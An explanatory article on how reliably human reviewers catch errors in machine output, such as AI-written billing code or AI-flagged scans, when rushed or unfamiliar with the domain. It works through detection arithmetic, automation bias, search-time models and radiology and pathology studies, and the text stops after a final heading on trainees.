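# How reliable is human review of machine output when reviewers are rushed or unfamiliar with the domain?

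## What does it mean to verify a machine's output, and how is reliability measured?

Human review of machine output means having a person check what a machine has produced before anyone uses it. Factories, hospitals and medical laboratories rely on it, and software companies now ask programmers to approve code that AI systems have written. For example, a programmer at a company that sells subscriptions might have five minutes to approve an AI system's change to the billing code or send it back, even though she has never seen that code before. If the change rounds some amounts the wrong way and she approves it, customers will pay the wrong sums until somebody notices.

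She is the reviewer, the person who checks an output and decides whether to accept it. Her approval puts a human name on the change, but we have to measure whether it also reduces the number of wrong invoices. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns in a paper on automated decisions (EDPS, 2025) that adding a human does not in itself ensure better outcomes, often because organisations set up the role badly or give the person too little control over the system.

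### Three kinds of human role

The programmer checks a finished change, which takes no effect until she decides whether to accept it. A pilot watching an autopilot supervises a system that acts continuously, and must notice when something is going wrong and step in. A radiologist who reads a scan on which software has marked suspicious regions receives advice from a machine while making her own decision.

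These roles correspond roughly to the levels that *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes for what human oversight can achieve. In a handover, a person takes control when the AI system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection means identifying inadequate behaviour and deciding whether to override it. The most demanding level is synergy, where people reject wrong outputs and trust right ones well enough that human and machine together do better than either alone. One person can hold several roles at once. In one example from the framework, a radiologist works with a diagnostic system, overrides its errors and reports recurring faults to the people who maintain it.

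Researchers have studied each role with different experiments, and a number from one role does not simply carry over to another. The most direct evidence for the billing case comes from studies in which people pass or reject finished items. Many of these studies are about industrial inspection. See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, for instance, reports an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories on how reliably inspectors judge precision parts for nuclear weapons. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a proposed value for the company's greenhouse gas emissions in a given year, and had to say whether the value was correct. The researchers had written the proposals by hand, including the errors, and labelled them as coming from an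 AI. The task has the same form as code review, although the participants were lay people and each item took them about a minute.

Studies of supervision, many of them from aviation, help show whether people keep watching a machine that seldom fails, but they are a poor source for the share of errors a reviewer catches when every item requires a verdict. Studies of advice usually compare people who have a machine's help with people who do not. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews this work in medicine and describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference well within chance. The model alone scored 92%, so access to an accurate model evidently does not by itself make its users as accurate. The 76% does not measure the share of the model's errors that physicians caught, because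 it also reflects the physicians' own mistakes. Sánchez also cautions that the evidence that AI advice makes clinicians worse comes from single studies or weak designs, so the size and duration of the harm remain uncertain.

### The arithmetic of a review

Suppose the AI system sends 1,000 billing changes to a reviewer. The *defect rate*, p, is the share of outputs reaching the reviewer that contain an error that matters. Somebody has to decide which errors matter; a wrong invoice does, though a clumsy variable name probably does not. The *detection probability*, d, is the chance that the reviewer catches an error that is present. A *false rejection* occurs when she rejects a correct output, and f is the share of correct outputs she rejects. An *escaped defect* is an error that passed review.

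Of all the outputs, a fraction p(1 − d) is wrong and accepted, and a fraction (1 − p)(1 − f) is right and accepted. The share of accepted outputs that are still wrong is therefore:

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose p is 10% and f is 5%. Then 100 of the 1,000 changes are defective and 900 are correct, and the reviewer approves 855 of the correct ones. If d is 60%, she catches 60 of the defective changes and approves the other 40, so 4.5% of the 895 changes the company accepts are defective. If d is 30%, she approves 70 defective changes, so 7.6% of the 925 accepted changes are defective.

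A manager who looks only at the approval rate would see 89.5% in one case and 92.5% in the other, and could not tell that the number of escaped defects had nearly doubled. Even a perfect reviewer and one who rejected one change in ten at random, without reading any of them, would both approve 900 changes, though the random reviewer would let 90 defects through.

| Reviewer (1,000 changes, 100 defective) | d | f | Approved | Correct changes rejected | Defects escaped | Share of approved changes that are wrong |
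|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 60% of defects | 0.6 | 0.05 | 895 | 45 | 40 | 4.5% |
| Catches 30% of defects | 0.3 | 0.05 | 925 | 45 | 70 | 7.6% |
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Rejects one in ten at random | 0.1 | 0.1 | 900 | 90 | 90 | 10% |

Whenever d equals f, as it does for the random reviewer, the formula reduces to p, so the accepted changes are wrong as often as the submitted ones. Review lowers the error rate among accepted changes only to the extent that the reviewer rejects wrong changes more often than right ones.

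### Finding out what d and f are

Estimating these quantities requires a way to know which outputs were wrong that doesn't rely on the reviewer's verdicts. Manufacturers re-examine samples of both the parts that passed inspection and the parts that were rejected. An article in the trade publication Wiley Industry News presents the results in a two-by-two table, calling bad parts that passed "slippage" and good parts that were rejected "false rejects". It adds that both figures depend on the whole production process as well as on the inspection, which agrees with the formula, where p matters as much as d.

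Sampling of this kind requires many re-examinations. If the billing company re-examined 100 accepted changes, it would expect to find four or five defects if the better reviewer had accepted them and seven or eight if the worse one had. Chance alone moves such counts by two or three either way, so the company could hardly tell the two reviewers apart. Relying on customer complaints would give it even less information, because it would count only the escaped defects that someone noticed.

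Experimenters avoid the difficulty by planting errors. Beck and colleagues knew the right answer for every table from an earlier round of expert labelling, so they could count how often participants accepted a wrong value (an escaped defect, which they call undercorrection) or rejected a right one (a false rejection, which they call overcorrection). Their results also show why a single value of d can mislead. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like spelling slips, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those in which the proposed value came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what counts as an emission. A reviewer's detection probability is an average over the errors the reviewer happens to see. A machine that stopped making careless slips but kept making conceptual mistakes would lower it, even if the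 reviewer hadn't changed.

False rejections vary just as much. The value proposed for one table was correct, but recognizing this required knowing the difference between two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. Only 21% of the verdicts on that value were right.

The rates d and f tend to move together. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the search for inaccurate and unfair outputs as a signal detection problem. Signal detection theory describes how an observer decides from uncertain evidence whether something is there. In this theory, a reviewer's results depend on how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones and on her threshold, the amount of evidence she needs before she rejects an output. Lowering only the threshold makes her stricter but no better at telling them apart. In the simplest version of the theory, where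 the evidence from right and wrong outputs follows two bell curves of equal width, a reviewer with d = 0.6 and f = 0.05 who lowers her threshold until she catches 81% of defects will also reject about 15% of the correct changes. On the 1,000 billing changes, she then misses 19 defects instead of 40 and sends back 135 good changes instead of 45. Whether that is better depends on what a wrong invoice costs compared with a delay.

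Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, doesn't show this trade-off. On the billing changes, the lenient version of the reviewer scores 91.5% and the strict version 84.6%. But in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, four of the seven items that counted towards the results were wrong, and at that defect rate the strict reviewer would score higher, at about 83% to the lenient one's 75%. The defect rate therefore matters when interpreting one of the experiment's main findings, that participants who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it. The sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct values. Suspicion improves accuracy when most of the suggestions are wrong, but it is less clear that it would do so in an office where nine changes in ten are sound.

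### Automation bias and automation complacency

The calculations so far would apply equally to a human colleague's work, but psychologists have long suspected that people check machines differently. *Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's output over one's own judgement or over contrary evidence. *Automation complacency* is reduced checking of a machine that has usually been right. The standard account of how the two relate is Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), which reviews experiments on both.

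Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong output. For example, an AI system attaches a note to a billing change saying that invoice totals stay the same, and the programmer reviewing it sees a line that contradicts the note but approves the change anyway. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, an automatic scanner marks two suspicious lines, and the programmer checks only those two and misses a worse fault in a third. Complacency looks different, as when the programmer skims a change after forty sound ones in a row.

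Parasuraman and Manzey say complacency appears when other tasks compete with the machine for a person's attention. They regard complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both, and the studies they reviewed found both in novices and experts. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish the two differently in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, linking automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice, so an omission counts as complacency. The older usage has an advantage for studying review because it separates the kind of error a person made from how much she checked.

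Complacency can cancel an improvement in the machine. If the AI system's defect rate fell from 10% to 5%, but the programmer relaxed and her detection probability fell from 0.6 to 0.2, she would still miss 40 defects in every 1,000 changes.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, concludes that the automation bias found in older research persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. Its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. One of the report's main examples is the emissions experiment, in which participants who had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a proposal rejected fewer of the wrong ones.

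That example is weaker than it first appears. The participants who had to type a correction also rejected fewer right values, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% versus 66%, though a fuller statistical model found no difference in accuracy. The extra work raised their threshold for rejecting a value. Every proposal in the experiment was also labeled as coming from an AI. Without a comparison group that saw the same proposals attributed to a human, the design cannot separate a preference for machines from a general willingness to accept any ready-made answer.

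A stricter measure counts only the cases in which a person first judged correctly and then switched to the machine's wrong answer. An earlier review proposed it, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, adopts it. The measure separates deferring to the machine from being unable to see the error. It requires a record of the person's first judgement, which a study of advice can collect but an ordinary code review cannot. When a defect escapes the billing review, nobody can tell from the approval whether the programmer saw the fault and deferred to the machine or never saw it.

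### Time, domain knowledge and prior vetting

The programmer's chance of catching an error depends on how much time she has, what she knows about the domain, and what others have done to vet the change before it reaches her. Gaube and colleagues argue that monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available, the person notices it, and she interprets it correctly. They expect too little time, among other things, to interfere with noticing, but experiments are needed to show how much it lowers the detection probability. Interpretation depends on experience. A programmer who has worked on billing for years may recognise at once that a mid-month refund needs different treatment from one at the end of the month, while a newcomer can read the same line slowly and find nothing odd about it.

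Prior beliefs also shape interpretation, and they can come from *prior vetting*, which is any assurance given before the review. This can be validation of the source or an earlier check of the same output. To validate the source, the company may have tested the AI system on several hundred old billing changes whose correct form it knew. That gives a fair estimate of p for changes of that kind, but doesn't show whether this particular change is sound. An earlier check of the same lines, by a colleague or a second AI system, can remove defects before the programmer begins. If the earlier reviewer had d = 0.6 and f = 0.05, the defect rate she faces falls from 10% to 4.5%.

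Good test results or a colleague's approval may also lead the reviewer to look less closely, and either may cover less than she thinks. Good test results on monthly invoices are weak evidence that a change to the tax on refunds is correct. A colleague's approval of the refund code is better evidence, provided the colleague had more than five minutes and knew how the tax works.

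## How many more errors get through when reviewers are rushed?

People who work faster usually make more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. A company that wants shorter reviews needs to know how many more errors its reviewers will miss. If a manager cuts the programmer's time per billing change from ten minutes to five, the programmer may miss a few more errors or several times as many. Engineers who study factory inspection have a simple model that predicts the increase, and experiments with radiologists and pathologists give some idea of whether its predictions are realistic.

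### A model of the search

An inspector who looks for a scratch on a metal sheet makes a series of glances. Suppose each glance has the same small chance, g, of landing on the scratch and revealing it, and that she doesn't remember where she has already looked. The chance that n glances all miss is (1 − g)ⁿ, which shrinks by the same proportion with every glance. The probability that she has found the scratch by time t is then:

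P(detect by time t) = 1 − exp(−t/T)

T is the mean search time, the average time she would need to find the scratch with no time limit. *Survey of Visual Search Performance Models* (Kee, 2017) traces the formula to work that Krendel and Wodinsky published in 1960. The engineer C. G. Drury later built it into a model of industrial inspection.

Suppose T is five minutes for an error in a billing change, as it would be if every ten-second look had a 3.3% chance of revealing the error. If 100 of the changes the programmer reviews each contain one such error, she misses about 14 of the errors at ten minutes per change, 37 at five and 67 at two. Halving the time from ten minutes to five multiplies the missed errors by about 2.7.

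Reviewers also find fewer errors per minute the longer they spend on a change. They find 63 of the 100 errors in the first five minutes, 23 in the next five and only 12 in the ten after that. Cutting a few minutes from a twenty-minute review therefore lets few extra errors through, but cutting them from a five-minute review lets through many more.

A searcher who remembered which lines she had checked, and never checked one twice, would do better. If one pass through the change took five minutes and she recognised the error as soon as she reached it, she would have a 40% chance of finding it within two minutes and would be certain to find it within five. Real inspectors probably fall somewhere in between, although the forgetful model usually fits industrial data well, according to Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger in *Two-component model of security inspection*. They tested that model on 416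 airport screeners, each of whom judged 40 X-ray images of bags, half with a bomb inside. Its curve closely fitted the timing of correct detections, with an average r² of about 0.8 (a perfect fit would be 1).

Reviewing code is harder to model than searching a suitcase, because a programmer may notice an error only after comparing two distant lines and thinking about what they do together. The five-minute figure is therefore an illustration rather than a measurement, but the model still helps show what is lost when a deadline shortens a review.

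This calculation needs two corrections. The first is for time the reviewer doesn't spend searching. Ghylin and colleagues separate search time from non-search time, such as the time it takes to decide whether a suspicious shape is a bomb. The programmer has to open the change, read its description and write down a verdict. If this takes one minute, a two-minute review leaves her one minute to search, and her chance of finding the error falls from 33% to 18%. In a ten-minute review, losing the same minute lowers her chance by only three percentage points.

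The second concerns errors she would not recognise however long she looked. Ghylin and colleagues call inspection resource-limited when more time improves the result, and data-limited when it does not because the inspector cannot decide correctly from what she sees. If the programmer knows enough about billing to recognise only 70% of the errors that reach her, the curve levels off at 70%.

| Chance of catching an error (T = 5 minutes) | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
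|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 33% | 63% | 86% | 98% |
| One minute goes on other work | 18% | 55% | 83% | 98% |
| She can recognise only 70% of errors | 23% | 44% | 61% | 69% |
| Both corrections | 13% | 39% | 58% | 68% |

With both corrections, a manager who extends a review from ten minutes to twenty raises the share of errors caught by ten percentage points, but extending it further adds almost nothing. Catching the remaining errors requires a reviewer who knows more about the domain.

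A company also doesn't always want the longest useful review. *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* is part of the research on the working speed at which the cost of time balances the cost of errors. If p is the defect rate, V the cost of an escaped defect and c the cost of a minute of review, the best time per item for the forgetful searcher is T × ln(pV/cT), provided that pV is greater than cT. With a defect rate of 10%, a cost of $500 per escaped defect and $1 per minute of review, the programmer should spend eleven and a half minutes on each change. If an escaped defect costs only $100, three and a half minutes is enough. If it costs $500 but the defect rate falls to 1%, the best time is zero, because even the first minute saves no more than it costs. Kee reports that Drury and Chi found support for models of this kind when they had ten people inspect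 printed circuit boards under different defect rates and costs.

All this assumes that T stays fixed. *The speed—accuracy trade-off in industry* points out that some workplace changes improve both quality and output. Telling an inspector to hurry makes her trade accuracy for speed along her existing curve, while better lighting or training can give her a better curve. In the airport study, screeners trained on a simulator took 5.7 seconds on average to spot a bomb, while untrained screeners took 9.1 seconds.

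### Experiments with rushed experts

The experiment that comes closest to halving a reviewer's time is from radiology. *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (2015) discusses a pilot study in which Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and seven colleagues asked five experienced radiologists to report on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. After the researchers measured their usual pace, each radiologist read 12 scans at that pace and another 12, of similar difficulty, twice as fast. The five made 6 major misses in 60 reports (10%) at normal speed and 16 in 60 (about 27%) at double speed. Four of the five did worse at the faster pace.

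The increase is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.032), but its size is very uncertain. If the reports are independent, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percentage points. The figures count misses per scan, and a scan may contain several important findings or none, so they do not directly give the probability of detecting a finding. If every scan had contained exactly one important finding, the search model would have predicted a rise from 10% to 32%, since halving the time replaces the miss rate with its square root. The observed 27% is close, but with so few scans the agreement may be luck. Sokolovskaya wanted a larger study at several hospitals, with a more typical mix of cases.

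Song, Zou and colleagues (2020) made a more direct estimate in *Clinically applicable histopathological diagnosis system for gastric cancer detection using deep learning*. They tested 12 pathology trainees on 100 slides of stomach tissue. One group used microscopes, a second read digital slides, and a third read digital slides with an AI system that marked suspicious areas. Every group worked once with a one-hour limit, or 36 seconds per slide, and once without a limit.

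Under the time limit, the share of cancers that the digital group caught fell by 16 percentage points, and the share of benign slides it judged correctly fell by 5 points. If the trainees had only become more lenient, they would have raised fewer false alarms, so they seem to have become worse at telling the two kinds of slide apart. If the programmer who catches 60% of defects and rejects 5% of good changes got worse by the same amounts, she would miss 56 defects in 1,000 changes instead of 40, and reject about 90 good changes instead of 45. The group with AI help got less worse under the limit, but with only 12 trainees across three groups, a few individuals could account for much of the difference.

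### Reading speed in ordinary practice

The relationship between speed and errors is much weaker in hospital records, where doctors choose their own pace, than in experiments that order radiologists to work at double speed, which few may choose to do.

*Computed tomographic colonography*, an observational study of CT scans of the colon at two centres, compares the time radiologists spent on scans they judged normal with the number of polyps they found. The researchers could estimate reading times for 4,862 scans, and normal scans took about half an hour on average. Radiologists who took longer found slightly more polyps. A 16% increase in reading time went with a 1% increase in the detection rate. Reading time had no clear relation to the share of reported polyps that proved real.

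This result and Sokolovskaya's are compatible with the same curve, though they may seem to conflict. In the billing example, a programmer who spends just over 23 minutes per change instead of 20 raises her detection probability by less than one percentage point. Cutting her time from 20 minutes to 10 lowers it by about twelve points. Radiologists who already spend half an hour on a scan may be on the flat part of their curve, where small differences in speed hardly matter but a large cut in time still would.

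The comparison is also weak because nobody assigned the radiologists their speeds, so the slower ones may have differed in skill or care as well. The researchers could not estimate a time for the first scan of each day, which suggests that they measured the interval between one report and the next. In that case, some of the recorded times would include phone calls and breaks, and errors in measuring time usually make its effect look smaller than it is.

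AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) reports on a conference talk by Stefan Lazic, a radiologist at a London teaching hospital. His two-year study similarly found that speed appeared to matter less than other human and technical factors. This comparison can also mislead, because radiologists slow down for difficult scans. The slow readings then include more scans that are easy to misread at any speed, which can hide the extra errors that rushing causes on scans of equal difficulty.

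Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* summarises Muroff and Berlin's objection that many papers on the subject rest on a few radiologists reading a limited number of scans. Muroff and Berlin accept this in a pilot study but not as a basis for conclusions about all radiologists. Their objection applies more to the size of the effect than to its existence. The experiments show that a severe enough cut in time does harm, but a hospital cannot use them to work out how many scans per hour are too many.

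### Does haste increase reliance on the machine?

A hurried reviewer can save time by searching less or by accepting what the machine proposes. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports a pathology experiment designed to observe the second directly. Its 28 participants, nearly all of them qualified pathologists, estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. They judged 20 images, first on their own and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown.

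The researchers counted an estimate of the share of tumour cells as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one common kind of DNA sequencing needs at least 25%. Experts switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one, the strict measure of automation bias, in 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or 7%. In 29 others, they switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one. Switching therefore introduced slightly more errors than it corrected, even though the AI brought the experts' estimates closer to the true values on average.

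The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. Experts who were initially correct and then received wrong advice must have followed it more than 7% of the time, so the figure does not mean that experts resist 93% of a machine's errors.

Time pressure did not change how often harmful switches occurred. There were 19 in 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 in 280 without it, but the sample is so small that a real increase of about four percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. The harmful switches appeared to be worse under pressure, with estimates missing the true value by 28 percentage points on average, compared with 19 without the countdown. But these averages come from 19 cases each, and the individual errors varied so much that chance could well have produced the gap. The researchers used only descriptive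 statistics for this part of the analysis.

Their evidence that experts relied more on the AI under time pressure is firmer. They measured how far each expert moved from their original estimate towards the AI's, with 0 for ignoring the AI and 1 for adopting its number. The average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown, which is statistically significant but small in practice. An expert who first said 20% and then saw the AI propose 40% would answer about 30% without time pressure and about 31% with it. The researchers suggest that greater reliance explains the larger errors, but such a small average shift could account for only a small part of them.

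Other experiments have had conflicting results on whether haste has this effect. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) varied how much time people had and how reliable their automated aid was. People under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their results when it was highly reliable and worsened them when it was unreliable.

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, found no such benefit. Their participants searched X-ray images of luggage for either 9 seconds or 4.5, without help or with an aid of high or low reliability. In the first experiment, the aid gave its advice before people inspected the image, and time pressure hurt performance as much with the aid as without it. Simply deferring to the reliable aid should have protected hurried participants from this effect. In the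 second experiment, people saw the advice after inspecting the image, and time pressure hurt only those who had no aid. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites Rieger and Manzey as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short, but Rieger and Manzey's main results are about performance. People can rely on an aid more often and still do no better if they rely on it in the wrong cases. The aid's reliability can't fully explain the disagreement, because Rieger and Manzey also used a highly reliable aid and found no improvement under time pressure.

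How long advice takes to check might explain more. When an aid marks a bag as safe, a reviewer can confirm this only by searching the bag, which takes as long as it would without the aid. If she is rushed, she has no time for that and can only accept the advice unchecked or disregard it. By contrast, an expert estimating tumour cells can quickly move her own number part of the way towards the AI's. Advice that shows where to look may even shorten the search, which could be why Song's trainees coped better with the time limit when the AI marked suspicious areas. None of these experiments varied the checking time while keeping the task the same, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

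The form of the deadline is a less convincing explanation, because the tumour and luggage experiments both set a limit of a few seconds per image, yet their results differ in direction. Whether reviewers look before or after they get advice probably matters more. Rieger and Manzey's second experiment suggests that people who have already looked for themselves can use advice without giving up their own search.

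Greater dependence on a good machine helped Rice's participants because their aim was to get as many answers right as possible. It doesn't offer the same benefit to a company that relies on review, because a programmer who defers to the AI approves every change. If 10% of the changes are defective, 90% of her verdicts are right, but every defect gets through.

### A deadline, a long queue and fatigue

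"Rushed" can describe at least three situations. A programmer reviewing code may have a fixed five minutes for each change. She may have thirty changes to finish by the end of the afternoon and decide for herself how to divide the time. Or she may have no time limit but have been reviewing since six in the morning. Programmers who report pressure to review faster could be in any of these situations.

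A time limit on each item stops the reviewer at the same point whether the item is easy or hard. The tumour experiment used this kind of countdown, but the researchers concede that real pathologists usually feel pressure from the number of cases waiting rather than from a time limit on each one.

When the time limit covers the whole queue, as in Song's experiment, a reviewer can spend more time on the hard items. The researchers rated 73 of their 100 slides as easy to diagnose. A trainee who spent 20 seconds on each of those would have had about 80 seconds for each of the other 27, more than twice the average of 36. A reviewer who divides her time well should therefore lose less accuracy under a shared limit than under a fixed limit per item with the same average. But she has to recognise which items are hard, and a change that looks routine may contain the worst error. If she misjudges her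 pace, she may also have to rush the last items in the queue.

The number of items someone reviews in a day doesn't show whether they were rushed or tired. A radiologist who reads 80 scans in ten hours spends as long on each scan as one who reads 40 in five hours, but has much longer to get tired. A legal limit on daily workload would therefore not guarantee enough time for each item.

Fatigue could lower detection in two ways. A tired reviewer may search more slowly, which lengthens T, or fail to recognise an error she is looking at, which lowers the ceiling. More time per item would compensate for searching slowly but not for failing to recognise errors.

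Comparing day and night shifts is a rough test of whether tiredness leads to more errors, because tiredness ought to be worse at night. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* compares 8,338 emergency reports that 14 junior radiologists at one hospital wrote by day and by night. Reviewers corrected 25% of the daytime reports and 22% of the night-time ones, a difference that could be due to chance, and ten of the fourteen radiologists had a lower correction rate at night. Correction rates varied far more between radiologists than between shifts. By day, reviewers corrected 13% of one radiologist's reports and 61% of another's.

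These figures don't indicate that night work made the reports worse, but they are weak evidence that fatigue is harmless. Patients and workload may have differed between shifts. The correction rate also depends on how carefully reviewers checked, so tired reviewers at night could have made the reports look better by missing more errors.

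## Does knowing the domain protect a reviewer from wrong output?

A programmer who doesn't know that some refunds must include sales tax won't notice when a billing change leaves it out, however long she has to review it. A colleague who knows the rule might also miss the error. In experiments, even very experienced radiologists have followed a machine's wrong suggestions, though usually less often than beginners. The size of their advantage varies widely between studies.

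### What knowledge adds

A reviewer who knows the domain can estimate the answer before she looks at the machine's. Suppose a customer moves from a $30 plan to a $60 plan halfway through the month. A programmer who knows how the company bills expects an invoice of about $45, so a test invoice for $60 looks wrong to her at once. A newcomer has no estimate to compare it with, and $60 may look right to him because it matches the price of the new plan.

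A reviewer who knows the domain also knows where to look. Someone who has repaired billing code for years knows that errors cluster around refunds and plan changes, and reads those lines first. In the search model, domain knowledge shortens the mean search time and raises the share of errors the reviewer can recognise at all.

Omissions are especially hard to catch because every line the reviewer sees may be correct. If an AI system adds a new subscription plan but no rule for customers who cancel it, a reviewer will notice the gap only if she expected a cancellation rule.

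Having an estimate of her own does not always justify overruling the machine, however. Take a simple yes-or-no question that the machine answers correctly 90% of the time and the reviewer, working alone, 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 260 of 1,000 items. The machine is wrong on 80 of those and the reviewer on 180, so she is right in only 31% of their disagreements. If p is the machine's error rate and a is the reviewer's own accuracy, the share of disagreements in which she is right is:

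p × a / [p × a + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

This is more than half only when a is greater than 1 − p, that is, when she is more accurate than the machine.

| Reviewer's accuracy alone | Disagreements she wins if the machine is right 90% of the time | Disagreements she wins if the machine is right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 31% | 4% |
| 90% | 50% | 8% |
| 95% | 68% | 16% |

A novice who defers to a good machine may therefore be acting sensibly, even though she lets its errors through. The calculation underestimates reviewers because it assumes that they overrule the machine whenever they disagree with it. In practice, a reviewer can look again when she disagrees. She can also know more about some questions than others. A programmer who is unsure about currency conversion may be certain about the tax on refunds, and should overrule the machine on that question even if it is more accurate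 than she is overall.

### Expertise, the case and the machine

General expertise is knowledge that the programmer could take to another company, such as how to divide a monthly charge. Familiarity with the particular case is narrower. She may remember that her company promised its first customers a fixed price for life, which an outsider could not learn from billing experience alone. She may also know how the machine fails. If the AI system tends to treat every currency as having two decimal places, she will check the invoices in yen.

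Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, also separate knowledge of a domain from knowledge of AI. They report that domain experts have less need for an explanation of each recommendation, because they can often decide from the raw data, and care more about how the model works overall. But general knowledge of AI doesn't include the faults of a particular system, so a person can understand how neural networks learn without knowing that the one they are reviewing mishandles yen.

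Most experiments on expertise compare people by qualification or years of practice. Participants usually judge strangers' records with an unfamiliar system, so the results mainly concern general expertise. A doctor who has met the patient, or who has used the same software for two years, might do better.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

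| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists scored almost the same when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that tested its radiologists only on such cases would not learn which of them could catch the machine's errors. Across all 40 mammograms, some of which came with wrong suggestions, the averages work out to about 62% correct for the inexperienced radiologists and 71% for the very experienced. The suggestions alone were right 70% of the time, so the inexperienced radiologists would have done better by copying every one.

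The right-hand column can understate how often radiologists detected errors, because one who rejected a wrong suggestion but then chose another wrong category still counted as incorrect. The very experienced may therefore have recognised more than 46% of the errors. The inexperienced were especially prone to follow suggestions that were more alarming than the truth. On the researchers' measure of bias in those cases, they averaged 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

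The radiologists saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so we can't tell how many of the 12 they would have rated correctly on their own. If those mammograms were harder, their difficulty explains some of the drop, and some of the experts' advantage is ordinary skill at reading hard images. Difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a drop of 60 percentage points.

Sánchez adds that the AI was simulated, that its error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the ratings. Radiologists who see a wrong suggestion once every three or four cases have more reason to become suspicious than those who see one a month, so radiologists might miss more errors from a more accurate system. But they might also look harder when a patient could be harmed. The experiment is good evidence that experience helps but doesn't fully protect reviewers, though the 20%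 and 46% figures are poor estimates of what would happen in a clinic.

Wrong advice from a human may have a similar effect. Sánchez describes another experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice harmed their diagnoses to a similar extent in both cases.

### When experts hold out and when they don't

In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists, three at each of three levels of experience, to look for aneurysms (bulges in the wall of an artery) on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with a commercial AI product and once without it, at least four weeks apart. The product had raised at least one false alarm on half the scans.

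Without the AI, the groups were about equally sure that the arteries it falsely marked were healthy. The inexperienced and the very experienced groups were each certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings, and the moderately experienced group in 18. When they saw the false alarms, the inexperienced were certain in only 7 readings and the moderately experienced in 14, but the very experienced were still certain in 19. The inexperienced also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with the false alarms, up from 9 without the AI.

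The type of error may explain why the experts resisted wrong output here but not in the mammography experiment. Most of the false alarms were loops in an artery or small natural widenings where a branch begins. A specialist in brain imaging has seen many of these and can check a marked spot by looking at it. A BI-RADS category is a graded judgement about a whole examination, so a reviewer can check it only by making the judgement again. Sánchez proposes a similar explanation for why AI seems to help doctors more when it marks something on an image than when it offers a diagnosis, but notes that nobody has tested this explanation directly. The aneurysm study also included only three very experienced radiologists, so it could have missed a modest effect on experts.

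The software also helped the beginners, who found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. They correctly cleared 81% of the patients who had no aneurysm without the software and 66% with it, though this drop could be due to chance. A hospital might accept extra follow-up scans in order to find every aneurysm, but a software company whose main worry is needless delay might not accept a similar rise in false alarms.

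Experts seem less well protected when the machine leaves something out. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten people who read screening mammograms for Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. In the cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers caught a median of 71% without the prompts but only 39% with them. The exact figures are uncertain because the sample was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

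### Students and trainees

Two studies found that wrong advice hurt trainees more than it hurt people who had finished training, but neither study is strong enough to establish how much more.

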